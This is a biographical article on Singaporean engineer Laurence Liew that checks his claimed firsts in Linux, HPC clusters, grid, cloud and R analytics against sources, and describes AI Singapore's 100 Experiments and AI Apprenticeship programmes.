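# Laurence Liew: from Linux clusters and open-source analytics to AI Singapore

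## Education, early Linux work and an outline of the career

Laurence Liew is a Singaporean engineer and technology entrepreneur. He has directed industry innovation at AI Singapore (AISG), the national AI programme hosted by the National University of Singapore (NUS), since about the time the programme began in 2017. His job is to get organisations using AI and to train people who can build it. A profile in the magazine The Peak, *How to boost AI ecosystem for Singapore to become Smart Nation*, describes his two main schemes. In 100 Experiments (100E), an organisation brings a problem that no AI product on the market solves, and AISG supplies researchers, engineers and apprentices to work on it. The AI Apprenticeship Programme (AIAP) trains those apprentices, partly through the same projects.

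For most of the two decades before he took this public post, he worked in business, selling, building and supporting computing systems made from open-source software. His career is interesting largely because he moved from supplying a technology to organising a national effort to adopt one. Some habits seem to have carried over. In April 2017, shortly before he joined AISG, Liew told Ng (2017), in *Starting Up a Data Empire*, that degrees did not matter to him when he hired, and that he looked at what a developer had accomplished. Because data engineers and data scientists were scarce, he hired fresh graduates and trained them on the job.

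### Education

Liew has a bachelor's degree in engineering with first-class honours and a master's in knowledge engineering, both from NUS, according to SMU's *AI Past, Present and Now and Stories from the Trenches* (2022), an announcement of a lecture at Singapore Management University. The Org's *Laurence Liew*, an entry in an online staff directory, adds that the bachelor's was in mechanical engineering and lists the second degree as a master's in technology. Neither source gives a year for either degree. The closest indication of a date is in OECD's *Laurence Liew*, a speaker's note from the 2020s, which mentions more than 30 years of experience in technology leadership. Taken literally, this would mean he began working by the mid-1990s. A video title on Coursalytics' *Laurence Liew*, a page in a directory of executive courses, has "Dr." before his name, but the biography on the same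 page lists no doctorate.

Knowledge engineering is the branch of AI that aims to encode a specialist's know-how in a form a computer can apply. The engineer might interview a maintenance technician and write down the technician's reasoning as rules, such as "if the pump vibrates and its bearing is hot, suspect the bearing." A separate program, the inference engine, then applies the rules to each case. It can work forwards from the facts, using every rule whose conditions hold and adding each conclusion to the facts. It can also work backwards from a suspected fault, looking for rules that would establish it and checking whether their conditions hold. The rules and the engine together make an expert system. In the 1980s, expert systems were the main form of AI that businesses bought.

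Experts often cannot state what they know, and thousands of rules are hard to keep consistent. Machine learning, which underlies most AI today, avoids these problems by estimating patterns from large numbers of examples. Liew therefore had formal training in AI, but in an older branch than the one now dominant. Without a year for the degree, it is unclear whether he studied AI before he entered the Linux business or while he was already in it.

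### Linux, open source and clusters

Linux is an operating system, the software that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 as a student in Helsinki. It is open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code under its licence. Khoong (2001), an official of Singapore's Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), said in the speech *Moving towards Web-Enabled Mobile Devices* that a business with the source code can maintain the software itself or hire anyone competent to do so, and can find and fix faults and security holes quickly.

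Linux companies could not easily charge much for a program that anyone may copy, so they earned their money mainly from support, consulting, training and examinations. The American company Red Hat was the leading distributor. In a March 1999 interview with InternetNews, *Asia To Benefit From Linux and Apache, Says Red Hat CEO* (1999), its chief executive, Bob Young, claimed more than five million users. Linux as a whole had something over ten million at the time. A Red Hat "partner" could be a distributor, a hardware maker that bundled the software with its machines, or a school that taught Red Hat's courses.

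Early in his career, Liew also worked on high-performance computing (HPC) clusters. A cluster is a network of ordinary computers, called nodes, that split up a large calculation and exchange results. Linux suited clusters well because it carried no licence fee for each extra machine and engineers could modify it. Liew told Tang (2004), in *SCS expands Linux's role in Asia-Pacific*, that by early 2004 a respectable supercomputer could cost less than US$500,000, which he said had been unimaginable ten years earlier.

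### The career in outline

The first employer that Ng names is eLinux Pte Ltd, where Liew was chief technical officer. Coolbaugh (2001) dates the company to 1997 in *SLC/LWS 2001 Exhibit Floor*, a report from a Linux conference in Singapore, but it is not clear when Liew joined or whether he helped found it. At eLinux he hired Najib Ninaba, who had just finished polytechnic and national service, had taught himself Linux by reinstalling his own computer, and had looked after a cyber café's server. The two men set up businesses together from 2003.

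Squirro's *The AI Readiness Index*, a set of podcast notes, has the longest list of Liew's later posts. Neo4j's *Laurence Liew of 1degreenorth*, an author's page at a database company, adds a post missing from that list, and ISC's *Laurence Liew*, from a supercomputing conference, gives his title at Revolution Analytics. In *centos and HPC*, Liew (2008) wrote to the developers of CentOS, a free Linux system, to offer his team's help with cluster software.

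| Date | Post or work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2003 | Chief technical officer, eLinux | Ng |
| From November 2003 | Chief technical officer, Scalable Systems, a cluster business spun off from Singapore Computer Systems | Tang |
| 2007 | Design of the Alatum cloud service for Singapore Computer Systems | Squirro |
| By October 2008 | Project Kusu, software for managing clusters | Liew |
| No dates given | Head of Platform Computing's South Asian business and its Singapore research team | Squirro |
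| No dates given | Founder, 1degreenorth | Neo4j |
| Until the 2015 sale to Microsoft | General manager for Asia Pacific, Revolution Analytics | ISC |
| April 2017 | REAL Analytics, with Ninaba | Ng |
| From June 2017 | AISG, as its first employee | Squirro |

### Five claims and where they come from

A standard biographical note has followed Liew from event to event. In it he is a "visionary and serial technopreneur" who introduced Singapore's enterprises to five technologies. Coursalytics prints the fullest copy, with grounds for each claim:

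- Linux and open source in 1999, as Red Hat's first partner and authorised training centre in Asia Pacific.
- HPC clusters in 2001, by building the first one at the Institute of High Performance Computing, a government research institute.
- Grid computing, the pooling of computers that belong to different sites, in 2003, through a national pilot platform for IDA.
- Cloud computing in 2007, through Alatum.
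- Analytics with R, an open-source language for statistics, in 2011, by building Revolution Analytics' business in Asia.

Singapore FinTech Festival's *Laurence Liew* and QS's *Laurence Liew* carry a shorter version of SMU's note, with the same five technologies and years in nearly the same words. Speakers or their offices usually write such notes, and the organisers paste them in, so the copies count as one source, probably Liew himself. He was in a good position to know what he did, and others could easily contradict him about the employers and customers he names. But speaker's notes are written to recommend the speaker, and this one describes some events more than twenty years after they happened.

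The dates also differ between notes. According to Neo4j's page, Liew has promoted Linux and open source since 1998, a year earlier than the standard note gives, and built the "very first commercial Linux cluster" for a local research institute in 1999. The standard note gives 2001 for the institute's first cluster. If both refer to the same machine, at least one date is wrong.

According to AbeBooks' author biography, *Laurence Liew*, he "founded" Scalable Systems. Tang, writing within weeks of the company's launch, reported that Singapore Computer Systems had spun it off and remained a major shareholder, alongside a technology incubator and two unnamed staff members who were founders. Liew may well have been one of the two, so "founded" is defensible, but the word alone doesn't show that a listed company backed the venture.

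ISC's note likewise refers to "several successful exits", most recently Revolution Analytics. An exit normally means that founders or investors sell their stake in a company, but Revolution was a foreign firm whose Asian business Liew managed. Ng gives a clearer account, in which Liew and Ninaba set up five businesses, two of them their own companies and three the Asian headquarters of foreign firms. Three of the five were acquired.

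The notes are probably a good enough guide to where Liew worked and what he worked on, but they are much weaker evidence for any claim to a "first".

### The Red Hat claim of 1999

Linux had been in Singapore for some years by 1999, when eLinux was two years old. Harish Pillay, later Red Hat's chief technology architect in the region, helped found the Linux Users' Group (Singapore) in 1993, according to Free Software Magazine's *Harish Pillay*. Local companies were also interested in Linux. The group's volunteers planned their first conference, in 1999, as talks only, until firms contacted them and asked for booths, according to Coolbaugh (2001) in *Singapore Linux Conference/LinuxWorld Singapore 2001*.

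Few enterprises were using Linux, however. In April 2000, Webster (2000) reported in *IDG.net* that Lau Shih Hor, a Singaporean software director, had complained that the country was lagging and that people asked why they should risk not choosing IBM or Microsoft. Khoong's figures support Lau's complaint. Vendors shipped about 12,000 Linux computers in Asia Pacific outside Japan in the first half of 2000, and about 2% of them, some 240 machines, went to Singapore. One explanation Coolbaugh heard at the 2001 conference was that Singapore was rich enough that software licence costs mattered less there than in Indonesia or Malaysia. Anyone selling Linux to Singaporean companies in 1999 was early and faced a hard market. Ng's description of eLinux as "one of the pioneers" fits this evidence better than a claim that one man introduced the country's enterprises to Linux.

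The Red Hat part is more specific and harder to support. Squirro repeats it with the year 1999, but neither Squirro nor Coursalytics names the business that Red Hat appointed. eLinux is the obvious candidate, but the documents from 2000 and 2001 link it to other suppliers. In May 2000 Webster (2000), in *BW*, published an announcement by Linuxcare, an American service company that stressed its independence from any one Linux vendor. Under a memorandum of agreement, eLinux would deliver Linuxcare's full range of training courses in Singapore, along with technical and certification services. Ten months later Coolbaugh found eLinux at its conference booth with a curriculum that appeared to follow Linuxcare's and that supported the certificate of the Linux Professional Institute, which is also independent of vendors. The partners she listed were e-smith, Scyld Computing and Red Hat's competitor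 Linux-Mandrake. Her list ends with "and more", so she may have left out Red Hat, but that would be an odd omission if eLinux was then advertising itself as Red Hat's first training centre in the region.

The timing is tight but possible. Red Hat was only beginning to hand its training to partners in 1999. Matthews (1999), in *Global Knowledge Network Inc. Begins Nationwide Red Hat CE Training in October*, called the American training company Global Knowledge Red Hat's first Certified Training Partner, and Red Hat announced that Global Knowledge's courses would start that September in 15 cities. Webster (2000), in *LinuxPR*, reported that Red Hat had introduced its engineers' course in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Malaysia by April 2000, but did not name who taught it. Red Hat may therefore have authorised someone in Singapore to teach its courses in late 1999 or early 2000, and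 a Linux training company like eLinux would have been a natural choice.

"First partner in Asia Pacific" is the most doubtful part of the claim. Localised versions of Red Hat Linux existed in Japan, Taiwan and Korea by March 1999, according to InternetNews, and Red Hat probably needed local collaborators to produce them. Other Singaporean companies also had ties to Red Hat. A February 2000 *PRNewswire* headline (Webster, 2000) describes ACA Pacific as a Red Hat distributor. Linux Today's undated *Red Hat joins Donovan Systems in Asia Linux push* reports a "strategic partnership" with a Singaporean server maker whose staff had trained as Red Hat engineers. Neither item shows which company came first. The claim could still be true in a narrow sense, for instance if it means the first authorised training centre in South East Asia, but none of these documents names Liew or eLinux as a Red Hat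 partner of any kind. The first clear evidence of a connection dates from 2008, when Liew wrote that his team's Project Kusu was the foundation of Red Hat's HPC product.

By then he had long since moved from general Linux services to clusters, a move for which the early evidence is better. At the 2001 conference, the Linux Users' Group gave eLinux an award for its Beowulf clusters, the usual name at the time for supercomputers built from ordinary machines running free software. In his 2003 slides, *Integration of SGE into NPACI Rocks*, Ninaba introduced Scalable Systems as the former HPC team of Singapore Computer Systems' Linux Competency Centre. Ninaba had worked for Liew at eLinux and was now lead developer at Scalable Systems, where Liew was chief technical officer, so both men most likely moved from eLinux to the Centre between 2001 and 2003. It is unclear whether Singapore Computer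 Systems bought eLinux or only hired its cluster engineers.

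## Clusters, grids, cloud services and analytics, 2001 to 2017

By their own account, Liew and his colleagues helped develop Rocks from 2001. Rocks is an open-source toolkit from the San Diego Supercomputer Center for installing and managing Linux clusters, and much of Liew's work over the next few years grew out of it. Computers had become cheap, but someone still had to keep a hundred of them running the same software. If one node had an older version of a program than the others, a calculation spread across all of them could fail.

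According to the *Introduction* in the Rocks toolkit's user guide, the administrator was often a scientist with other work to do, who usually either ran an unstable cluster or stopped updating it and left known bugs and security holes in place. In *Configuring Large High-Performance Clusters at Lightspeed*, Papadopoulos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2005) counted 124 updated packages for one version of Red Hat Linux in less than a year, or about one every three days.

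### How Rocks builds a cluster

Earlier toolkits compared the nodes with one another and looked for differences. The Rocks developers decided to erase a node and reinstall everything. This is excessive for a single machine, but once the process is automatic, reinstalling a whole cluster takes less time than finding out which nodes have drifted. UC Regents' *ROCKS tutorial* (2008) and the developers' paper together give the steps:

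1. The administrator installs the front end, the machine that users log in to and that controls the others. This means loading the discs, answering seven screens of questions and waiting about half an hour.
2. The administrator starts a program on the front end that detects new machines on the network, then switches on the compute nodes.
3. Each node starts up from the network or a disc and requests a Kickstart file from the front end. Kickstart is Red Hat's system for unattended installation, and the file lists the software and settings that the node should have.
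4. A script on the front end writes that file on the spot, combining a general description of the node's type with local details from a database.
5. The node installs what the file lists and joins the cluster. The front end uses the same database to write the lists of nodes that its other services need.

A cluster may need several types of node, such as compute nodes and file servers, that share most of their software. Rocks stores the description of the shared software once and adds what differs for each type. The common alternative was to set up one machine by hand and copy its disk to all the others, which worked well only if the hardware was identical and the cluster's job never changed.

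Papadopoulos and his colleagues tried Rocks on a large scale in 2002, when they had a weekend to join two 128-node clusters at an oceanographic institute. Each rack of 32 nodes took about 20 minutes to install, and all 256 nodes took about two and a half hours. They ran the standard speed test for supercomputers on 240 of the nodes, and the machine ranked 233rd in the world that November. Restoring the two original clusters took just over 40 minutes. Because they had written Rocks themselves, the test is better evidence of its speed than of how easily a beginner could use it.

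Rocks can be extended with "rolls", packages that each add a particular capability. A roll contains both software and the instructions for setting it up, so the addition survives each reinstallation. San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Scalable Systems Releases a New, Enhanced Rocks Roll* (2009) describes one that Liew's company made for Intel's programming tools. It installed Intel's compilers, which turn a scientist's code into a program the processor can run, along with mathematical libraries and software for passing messages between nodes. The date on the page is almost certainly wrong, because the page names Liew as chief technology officer of Scalable Systems, a job he had left by April 2009, and lists support for a 64-bit technology that Intel introduced in 2004 as due later in the year.

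### The Grid Engine scheduler

A cluster with many users also needs a job scheduler. A user submits a job, which consists of a program and a request for resources, such as 16 processors for six hours. The scheduler queues the job, tracks which nodes are free and starts the job when enough are free. Without a scheduler, two people might run programs on the same nodes while other nodes sat idle.

Rocks 2.0 came with a scheduler called Portable Batch System, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The Singapore team wanted to replace it with Grid Engine, an open-source scheduler from Sun Microsystems. Rocks could install Grid Engine automatically only if someone packaged it in Red Hat's RPM format, and in December 2001 the team could find nobody who had. The team released its own package on 23 January 2002, which Ninaba described, with a question mark, as the first ever. The first version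 only packaged ready-made program files. The team built later versions from the source code, fixed faults users reported and, with permission, included some changes by a developer at SuSE, another Linux company.

The team ended up with two variants. In the one for ordinary Red Hat clusters, the nodes shared a single copy of Grid Engine's files over the network. This was simple, but every node depended on the same file server, which got busier as the cluster grew. In the Rocks variant, each node had its own copy of the programs, settings and working files. With separate copies, the nodes could again become inconsistent, but Rocks could correct that by reinstalling them.

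From version 2.3.0, Rocks included Grid Engine in every installation. Administrators had to switch it on by creating an empty file with a particular name, because it was not yet the default. Rocks then set up the queues and started a small program on each compute node to receive and run jobs. Other projects used the ordinary Red Hat variant as a base for their own packages. By 2005 Grid Engine had its own roll. The copyright line of its manual, *SGE Roll* (2005), lists the Regents of the University of California and the Singaporean company Scalable Systems.

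Rocks' published credits list Liew and Ninaba directly after the San Diego developers, so the company's description of itself as a "co-developer" is well founded. It is harder to tell how much of the code Liew wrote. Ninaba was the lead developer and presented the packaging work, and Liew's part may have been mostly direction and sales.

### Scalable Systems

Tang dates Scalable Systems' separation from Singapore Computer Systems (SCS) to November 2003, but Ninaba's slides from a workshop that September already show the new company's full name, including "Pte Ltd", next to an SCS e-mail address. The founders may have registered the company some months before its formal launch, or started using the name early.

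By January 2004 the team had built three clusters at NUS, some of them while it was still part of SCS. The largest had 128 nodes and belonged to the School of Computing. A 60-node cluster served the university's alliance with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a 32-node cluster went to the NUS supercomputing unit. Tang also understood that the team had built a cluster at Nanyang Technological University (NTU).

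The company planned to sell a supported version of Rocks across the region. Under memoranda of understanding with Dell and Intel, it would offer the software on Dell machines with Intel processors. It started with Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Australia and New Zealand, where it would not need to translate anything. Japan was the biggest potential market in the region, but Liew told Tang that the company would have to resolve language support and security issues before it could enter North Asia. He also said that there was money in Linux support, but still only a small amount.

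Rocks was free, so Scalable Systems had to charge for help, much as Red Hat did with Linux. Falling hardware prices favoured this kind of business. Four years after Liew's remark about supercomputers for under US$500,000, UC Regents put the price of a cluster capable of a trillion calculations a second at under US$100,000, close to the cost of employing one full-time administrator. At that price, a customer had good reason to pay for help that saved an administrator's time.

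Engineering companies were a natural market. According to sugree's blog post *Grid Adoption in Singapore* (2005), Liew said in December 2005 that they were already running design software on clusters, including Fluent, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, and Cadence, which is used for electronic circuits.

### The first cluster at the Institute of High Performance Computing

Chng (2018) provides the best independent check on the claim that Liew built the first cluster at the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC) in 2001. Writing in *Zero To 30*, the National Supercomputing Centre's history of supercomputing in Singapore, she lists the institute's hardware in late 2000. The list has machines from Cray, IBM, Convex and NEC, along with high-end workstations, but no Linux cluster. This is consistent with a first cluster in 2001, and it is evidence against the 1999 date in another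 of Liew's notes, if that note refers to the same machine.

Chng does not mention Liew or Scalable Systems in the book. She tells the story mainly through officials, scientists and executives, and she does not say who built the institute's clusters, so the omission is only weak evidence against him. eLinux won an award for its clusters in 2001, which shows that his team could have built the institute's.

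The evidence contradicts the wider claim that he introduced the country to clusters. NUS installed a cluster of Compaq servers in 2000, and Chng writes that lecturers there had experimented with clusters before that because they found the national supercomputer hard to use. The fullest version of his standard note, on Coursalytics, also includes the claim that Liew and his team built "most of the initial HPC clusters" at three universities. Tang's report supports this for NUS and partly for NTU, but doesn't mention the third, Singapore Management University.

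### The national grid

*Integrating Linux Clusters into the Grid*, published in Dr. Dobb's, notes that a cluster is in one place and under central control. In a grid, each site keeps its own machines, and software passes jobs between sites. The owners must therefore agree on who may use which resources and how their systems will recognise one another's users.

Singapore set up a National Grid Office in 2003 to do this for its research computers. IHPC, NUS, NTU and two biology institutes took part. Planners expected each organisation to save 20% to 30% over five years. The institutions would spend nearly S$30 million on supercomputers without a grid, and less than S$20 million with one. Users of the National Grid Pilot Platform submitted jobs through an online scheduler. Between April 2005 and June 2006, defence research used 60% of the capacity and the life sciences used 36%.

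The National Library Board, for example, used the platform to archive more than 1,000 websites in seven days, a task that would have taken a single processor five months, according to IMDA, the government agency that succeeded IDA. Archiving suits a grid unusually well because each website is a separate job and the computers hardly need to communicate.

Other work was harder to share. The sites had different hardware and operating systems, and some programs had to be modified before they would run elsewhere. Software licences were the biggest obstacle, since a university's licence did not cover outsiders who used its computers through the grid. Lee Hing Yan, the grid office's deputy director, told Chng that researchers without computers were keen to use the grid but that owners were less willing to share, so machines could sit idle while people waited. The pilots worked technically, but the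 government later turned to cloud computing, and the participants went back to using their machines for their own work.

According to the biographical note, Liew was "building and operating" this platform in 2003, and it belonged to IDA. Chng places the grid office under a different agency, A*STAR, which runs the public research institutes. IDA was in charge of the later, commercial phase, so the note probably names the platform's eventual owner rather than its owner in 2003. Liew's company was a plausible contractor because Ninaba reported in 2003 that work was under way to combine Rocks and Grid Engine with Globus, the standard software for linking sites into a grid. But neither Chng nor the officials who spoke about the grid name the builder, and the evidence for Liew's role comes from his own notes.

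Whether it was Singapore's first grid depends on the definition, because NUS launched a grid of ordinary PCs in the same year, though it belonged to a single university.

### Platform Computing

Liew next moved to a larger company, Platform Computing, a Canadian seller of software for clusters and grids. Platform announced that it had agreed to hire the "principals" of Scalable Systems to help set up an Open Source Grid Development Center in Singapore, which would begin by supporting Rocks and contributing to its development. Platform had already been marketing Rocks for two and a half years. The surviving copies of the announcement are undated, but Liew was still at Scalable Systems in December 2005, so it most likely dates from 2006.

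This affects how to read the "several successful exits" in one of Liew's notes. Platform did not announce that it was buying Scalable Systems, its shares or its products, and LXer, a Linux news site, also reported an agreement to hire people. The public evidence therefore indicates a recruitment, though the deal may also have included a payment to the old company's owners, as such deals can. SCS and a technology incubator had been major shareholders alongside the founders, so any proceeds would not have gone to Liew alone.

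At Platform he directed research and development in high-performance computing, according to his author biography on AbeBooks. He was apparently still there in April 2009, when the company announced a Cloud Innovation Centre in Singapore and gave what looks like his e-mail address as a contact. The centre offered free software, consultants and training, and aimed to reach more than 600 managers and engineers in three years, according to insideHPC's *This week Platform Computing announced a new innovation center* (2009). Qualified start-ups could also use Platform's products. The company gave away training to create a market, an approach similar to that of the public programmes Liew later ran.

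### The Alatum cloud service

A cloud service avoids some of the difficulties that held back the national grid because one provider owns the computers and rents them out. The provider does not need the machines for its own research, and it can negotiate software licences that let customers pay by use. Cloud providers usually divide each physical computer into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, so customers can share the hardware without seeing one another's work.

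IDA invited companies to offer such services in November 2007 and chose three consortia on 17 June 2008, one of them led by SCS. IDA's fact sheet *National Grid* (2008) lists prices from S$0.33 per processor core per hour. At that rate, an animation studio that needed 100 cores for ten hours would pay about S$330. IDA expected more than 3,000 small and medium-sized firms to use the services by 2011. It also helped with demand by committing to support up to 40% of the load for application hosting, according to Kok, who spoke for a commercial grid consortium in Computerwoche's *Commercial grid computing platform launched in Singapore*.

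SCS and Hewlett-Packard launched their service, Alatum, on 29 October 2008. At the launch, IDA's chief executive called it a grid service throughout his speech, *Address By RADM(NS) Ronnie Tay* (Tay, 2008). Alatum later continued as a cloud service. Singtel, the telecommunications company that came to own it, cited Alatum when Singtel won a two-year contract to supply cloud services to the government (Singtel, 2012).

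Liew writes in his note that he designed both the business and the technology of Alatum in 2007. Bidding opened in November of that year, so he could have done this only at the planning stage. He was probably working for Platform by then, which would make him an outside designer or a supplier. This fits with Alatum's use of four Platform products, including its job scheduler and virtual machine manager, as reported in Scientific Computing World's *Singapore grid computing service improves system management*. Someone at Platform must have worked closely with SCS, and Liew, who had come from SCS, was an obvious candidate. However, none of the launch documents name him.

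He may well have helped to design one of Singapore's first local cloud services. Saying that he introduced the country's enterprises to the cloud would overstate his role, because two other consortia won places on the same day and IDA's fact sheet already compared their prices with those of overseas providers.

### R and Revolution Analytics

The standard note's last claim, dated 2011, is about R and the American company Revolution Analytics. In a few lines of R, a user can load a table of sales, fit a model that predicts next month's figures and draw a chart. Thousands of free add-on packages supply methods for particular fields.

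Companies had two difficulties with R. Nobody was obliged to help when something broke, and R normally held all its data in the computer's working memory, so a large enough table would not fit. Revolution sold a supported version with functions that read data from disk in blocks. To find an average, for example, the program adds up and counts the values in each block, then divides the grand total by the total count. Fitting a linear model is similar. If the model has 20 coefficients to estimate, the program can reduce each block to a 20-by-20 table of sums and a list of 20 more, however many rows the block has. It then adds up the tables and lists from all the blocks and solves for the coefficients once. Different nodes of a cluster can work on different blocks, so Liew's earlier experience with clusters was useful.

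As General Manager for Asia Pacific, he was responsible for Revolution's business in Asia and for a Centre of Excellence for Analytics that the company ran in Singapore with IDA, according to ISC's note. He also proposed and led the development team that made Revolution's version of R available in the cloud. These claims are probably accurate, since they are specific and involve a well-known employer and a government agency, but they come only from biographical notes, which give no figures for the centre's budget, its trainees or the company's sales in Asia.

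R reached version 1.0 in 2000, and statisticians in Singapore had almost certainly used it long before 2011. Liew could bring a company that would sell R to businesses and take responsibility for it.

Microsoft bought Revolution Analytics in 2015 and built R into its SQL Server database the following year. The sale gave the company's owners an exit, but ISC's note does not show whether Liew was one of them.

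### From 2015 to 2017

Little is known about the next two years. ISC's note mentions the purchase but does not list a job for Liew at Microsoft. He may have founded 1degreenorth in this period. By April 2017 he was at REAL Analytics with Ninaba.

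## The move to AI Singapore and the work of its Director of AI Innovation

The government launched AISG on 3 May 2017, a few weeks after Liew talked to Ng about hiring for REAL Analytics. The National Research Foundation's launch announcement, *AI.SG* (2017), promised up to S$150 million over five years. The foundation funded the programme and directed it with five other public bodies: the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, the Economic Development Board, IMDA, the start-up backer SGInnovate, and IHiS, which runs IT for public healthcare. Ho Teck Hua, a deputy president of NUS, became AISG's executive chairman.

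AISG's three objectives were to use AI on large social problems, fund research, and spread AI through industry. The third included a target of 100 projects and proofs of concept, starting in finance, healthcare and city management. This target, for what became Liew's best-known programme, was set before he took the job.

The Org and Squirro both say he started in June 2017. They may both have the date from him, but it fits the other evidence. He was still at REAL Analytics in April, and by 4 December he was speaking in public as AISG's Director for AI Industry Innovation, according to *Can't find local AI talent?* (2017), an article by GovTech, the government's technology agency. GovInsider's 2018 interview, *Singapore’s plan to get ahead on AI*, adds that he had set up Singapore's first AI lab with SingTel in the 1990s. If so, he was returning to AI after two decades. The claim is not among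 the five in his standard note, which is odd because the note lists many other firsts.

### What the post covers

In March 2018 Singapore Management University described AISG as having three parts: research, technology and innovation. Liew ran innovation. His title had dropped the word "industry" and become Director of AI Innovation by December 2023, when Teddy-Ang (2023) listed the core team in *Anchoring Deep National Capabilities in AI*. This looks like a shortened title rather than a new job, and an undated speaker's page from E-commerce Expo uses both titles for him.

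The website hosting AI Singapore's *FAQs* lists 100E, AIAP, the AI Readiness Index, advisory work, technical standards and platform engineering under innovation. Other directors run the other areas. In Teddy-Ang's list, Simon Chesterman heads governance, Bryan Low research and Ng See Kiong technology. Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of the sovereign wealth fund GIC, runs AI products, according to AI Singapore's *Dr Leslie Teo*. These include SEA-LION, a family of open-source language models for Southeast Asian languages, so AISG's best-known research on language models is not Liew's work. The boundary between innovation and products has probably moved a little, since Liew was promoting TagUI, a free tool that automates routine computer tasks, in 2018, and the website now lists it under products.

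Ho stepped down on 30 June 2026. Christian Wolfrum, the provost of NTU, took over the next day, according to *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026), an announcement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. NTU has also joined NUS as a host of the programme. The ministry did not mention Liew or any other director. An undated speaker's note from the Marketing Society calls Liew Director of AI Innovation. He probably still holds the post in late 2026, since there is no sign that he has left, but no dated statement since the handover seems to confirm it.

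### How a 100E project works

A project starts with a company's problem. Surbana Jurong, an infrastructure consultancy and one of the first sponsors, wanted to predict which lifts would break down. Other early projects assessed chronic wounds in diabetic patients and planned routes for delivery vehicles.

AISG then screens the problem, which must have no ready-made solution. Engineers must also be able to solve it with existing AI methods and limited research, according to Billy Teo, who wrote about the scheme for IMDA in September 2018. Liew told GovInsider that rejecting problems with ready-made solutions kept AISG from taking business from local companies. If a company asked for facial recognition, his team would refer it to a firm that already sold the technology. He also wanted applicants to have their own engineers who could help build the system and learn from the work.

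The review of the proposal and sample data takes about two months, according to AI Singapore's *How long does it take for my proposal to be approved?*. An approval committee, which meets seven or eight times a year, then decides. By September 2018, AI Singapore had engaged close to 120 companies and started about ten projects.

In his slides *Becoming an AI First Nation*, Liew (2024) breaks the seven months of building into tasks. The team first learns the company's business, then gathers and cleans its data. For lifts, the data might be fault logs, repair dates and sensor readings. The engineers turn these records into features, which are values a model can use, such as the number of faults a lift had last month. They train a simple baseline model and run it early in the company's test systems, so that they can find any problems connecting the two while there is time to fix them. They then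 try to improve the model's accuracy by studying its errors, adding features and adjusting its settings. Finally, they run a last round of tests, write the documentation and take the company's staff through the code.

The company receives a minimum viable product (MVP), which Liew stressed in 2017 made 100E very different from a university research project. AISG's later pages often use the term "minimum viable model", a more modest promise, because a model that works in tests may need more engineering before staff can rely on it. In his slides, Liew also offers other organisations a version of the apprenticeship and suggests that they hire the graduates to put the finished model into production.

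### Who pays and who owns the result

Under the 2017 scheme, AISG gave university researchers up to S$250,000 per project. The company matched the grant, 30% in cash and 70% in kind, mostly through its own engineers' time. For a full grant, that came to S$75,000 in cash and S$175,000 in kind.

By January 2024 there were two tracks. University and institute researchers still built the longer projects, while AISG's own engineers and apprentices built those on the industry track. For industry projects, AISG kept both the S$180,000 grant and the company's cash to pay for the team. In his slides, Liew summarises the company's share as 30% cash and 70% manpower. These percentages apply to the S$180,000, since the minimum for manpower in AI Singapore's FAQs is S$126,000, or 70% of that amount.

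The cash share should then be S$54,000, but the published figure is S$75,816, which includes overhead and sales tax. The two figures match exactly if AISG adds 30% for overhead, making S$70,200, and then 8% tax, the rate in 2023. Before the company's overhead and tax, the whole project is worth S$360,000, and AISG contributes half. A company could therefore get a custom AI system for about S$76,000 in cash if it could spare the staff.

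| | 2017–18 | January 2024, industry track | January 2024, research track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 18 months | 7 months' work within a 9-month collaboration | 12 to 18 months |
| AISG grant | Up to S$250,000 | S$180,000 | S$330,000 |
| Company's cash, before overhead and tax | Up to S$75,000 | S$54,000 | At least S$99,000 |
| Company's manpower | Up to S$175,000 | At least S$126,000 | At least S$231,000 |
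| Builders | Researchers and the company's engineers | AISG engineers and apprentices | Researchers and their team |
| Source | GovInsider | AI Singapore | AI Singapore |

On the industry track, the company owns the intellectual property outright. On the research track, it shares ownership with the researchers' institution if it pays 30% in cash, and owns all of it if it pays 50%. In all cases, the researchers' side may keep using the project's results for research.

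The move from professors to an in-house team is probably the biggest change to 100E, and Liew's second programme made it possible. AISG could not have built dozens of systems itself with the four engineers and data scientists it had in 2018.

A later version of the terms, in AI Singapore's *100 Experiments*, shortens the work to six months and cuts the grant to at most S$150,000. It also adds a three-month proof of concept, in which two or three engineers test whether an idea works before the company commits to a full project. AI Singapore recommends this shorter option both to companies new to AI and to companies that already have an AI centre, so the intended customers are unclear. It had offered something similar before, in "Short Industry Projects" of up to four months.

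### Who the sponsors are

On his AISG author page, Liew says he spends part of his time speeding up SMEs' adoption of AI through 100E. Teddy-Ang's November 2023 breakdown of sponsors suggests that few SMEs have taken part directly. Multinationals made up 32% of sponsors, start-ups 27%, public agencies 24%, SMEs 10% and large local companies 7%. Only 1% of sponsors were SMEs that wanted AI for their own use. The other SMEs were solution providers, which build technology to sell to others.

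The terms help to explain this. A small firm with an ordinary problem should buy a product, and the screening directs it to one. A small firm with an unusual problem still needs usable data, spare engineers and S$76,000. About half of all sponsors were solution providers, and some of their products may have reached small firms later, but AISG's figures don't show how many. Start-ups are often small companies too, so the 10% figure somewhat understates the share of small businesses. Even so, 100E looks better suited to organisations that already have technical staff than to the typical SME.

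### The AI Apprenticeship Programme

AI Singapore's *Reflecting on 5 Years of AIAP’s Growth and Impact*, a post Liew wrote in August 2023, gives his account of how AIAP began. He had a team of four and a target of 100 projects, and he wanted most of his engineers to be Singaporeans. His first recruitment drew over 300 résumés, but only ten were from Singaporeans, and he hired one of them. He decided to train the other engineers he needed himself, choosing people who had taught themselves machine learning but could not get hired because they had never taken a real project from start to finish.

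Liew is the only source for the numbers, which he gave six years later, but the shortage is well documented. In December 2017 he was already saying that Singapore had AI researchers but lacked engineers who could write production-quality software. The solution also resembled how he had hired at REAL Analytics.

AISG announced the programme in November 2017. The first 13 apprentices started in May 2018, and Liew hoped to train 200 in three years. The original plan, for new graduates, was three months of classes and six months on a 100E project. The classes later shrank to about two months and the projects grew to seven. The intake also widened. Iswaran (2018), in *Speech by Minister S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information*, described a life sciences graduate without a computing background who was working on the Surbana Jurong lifts.

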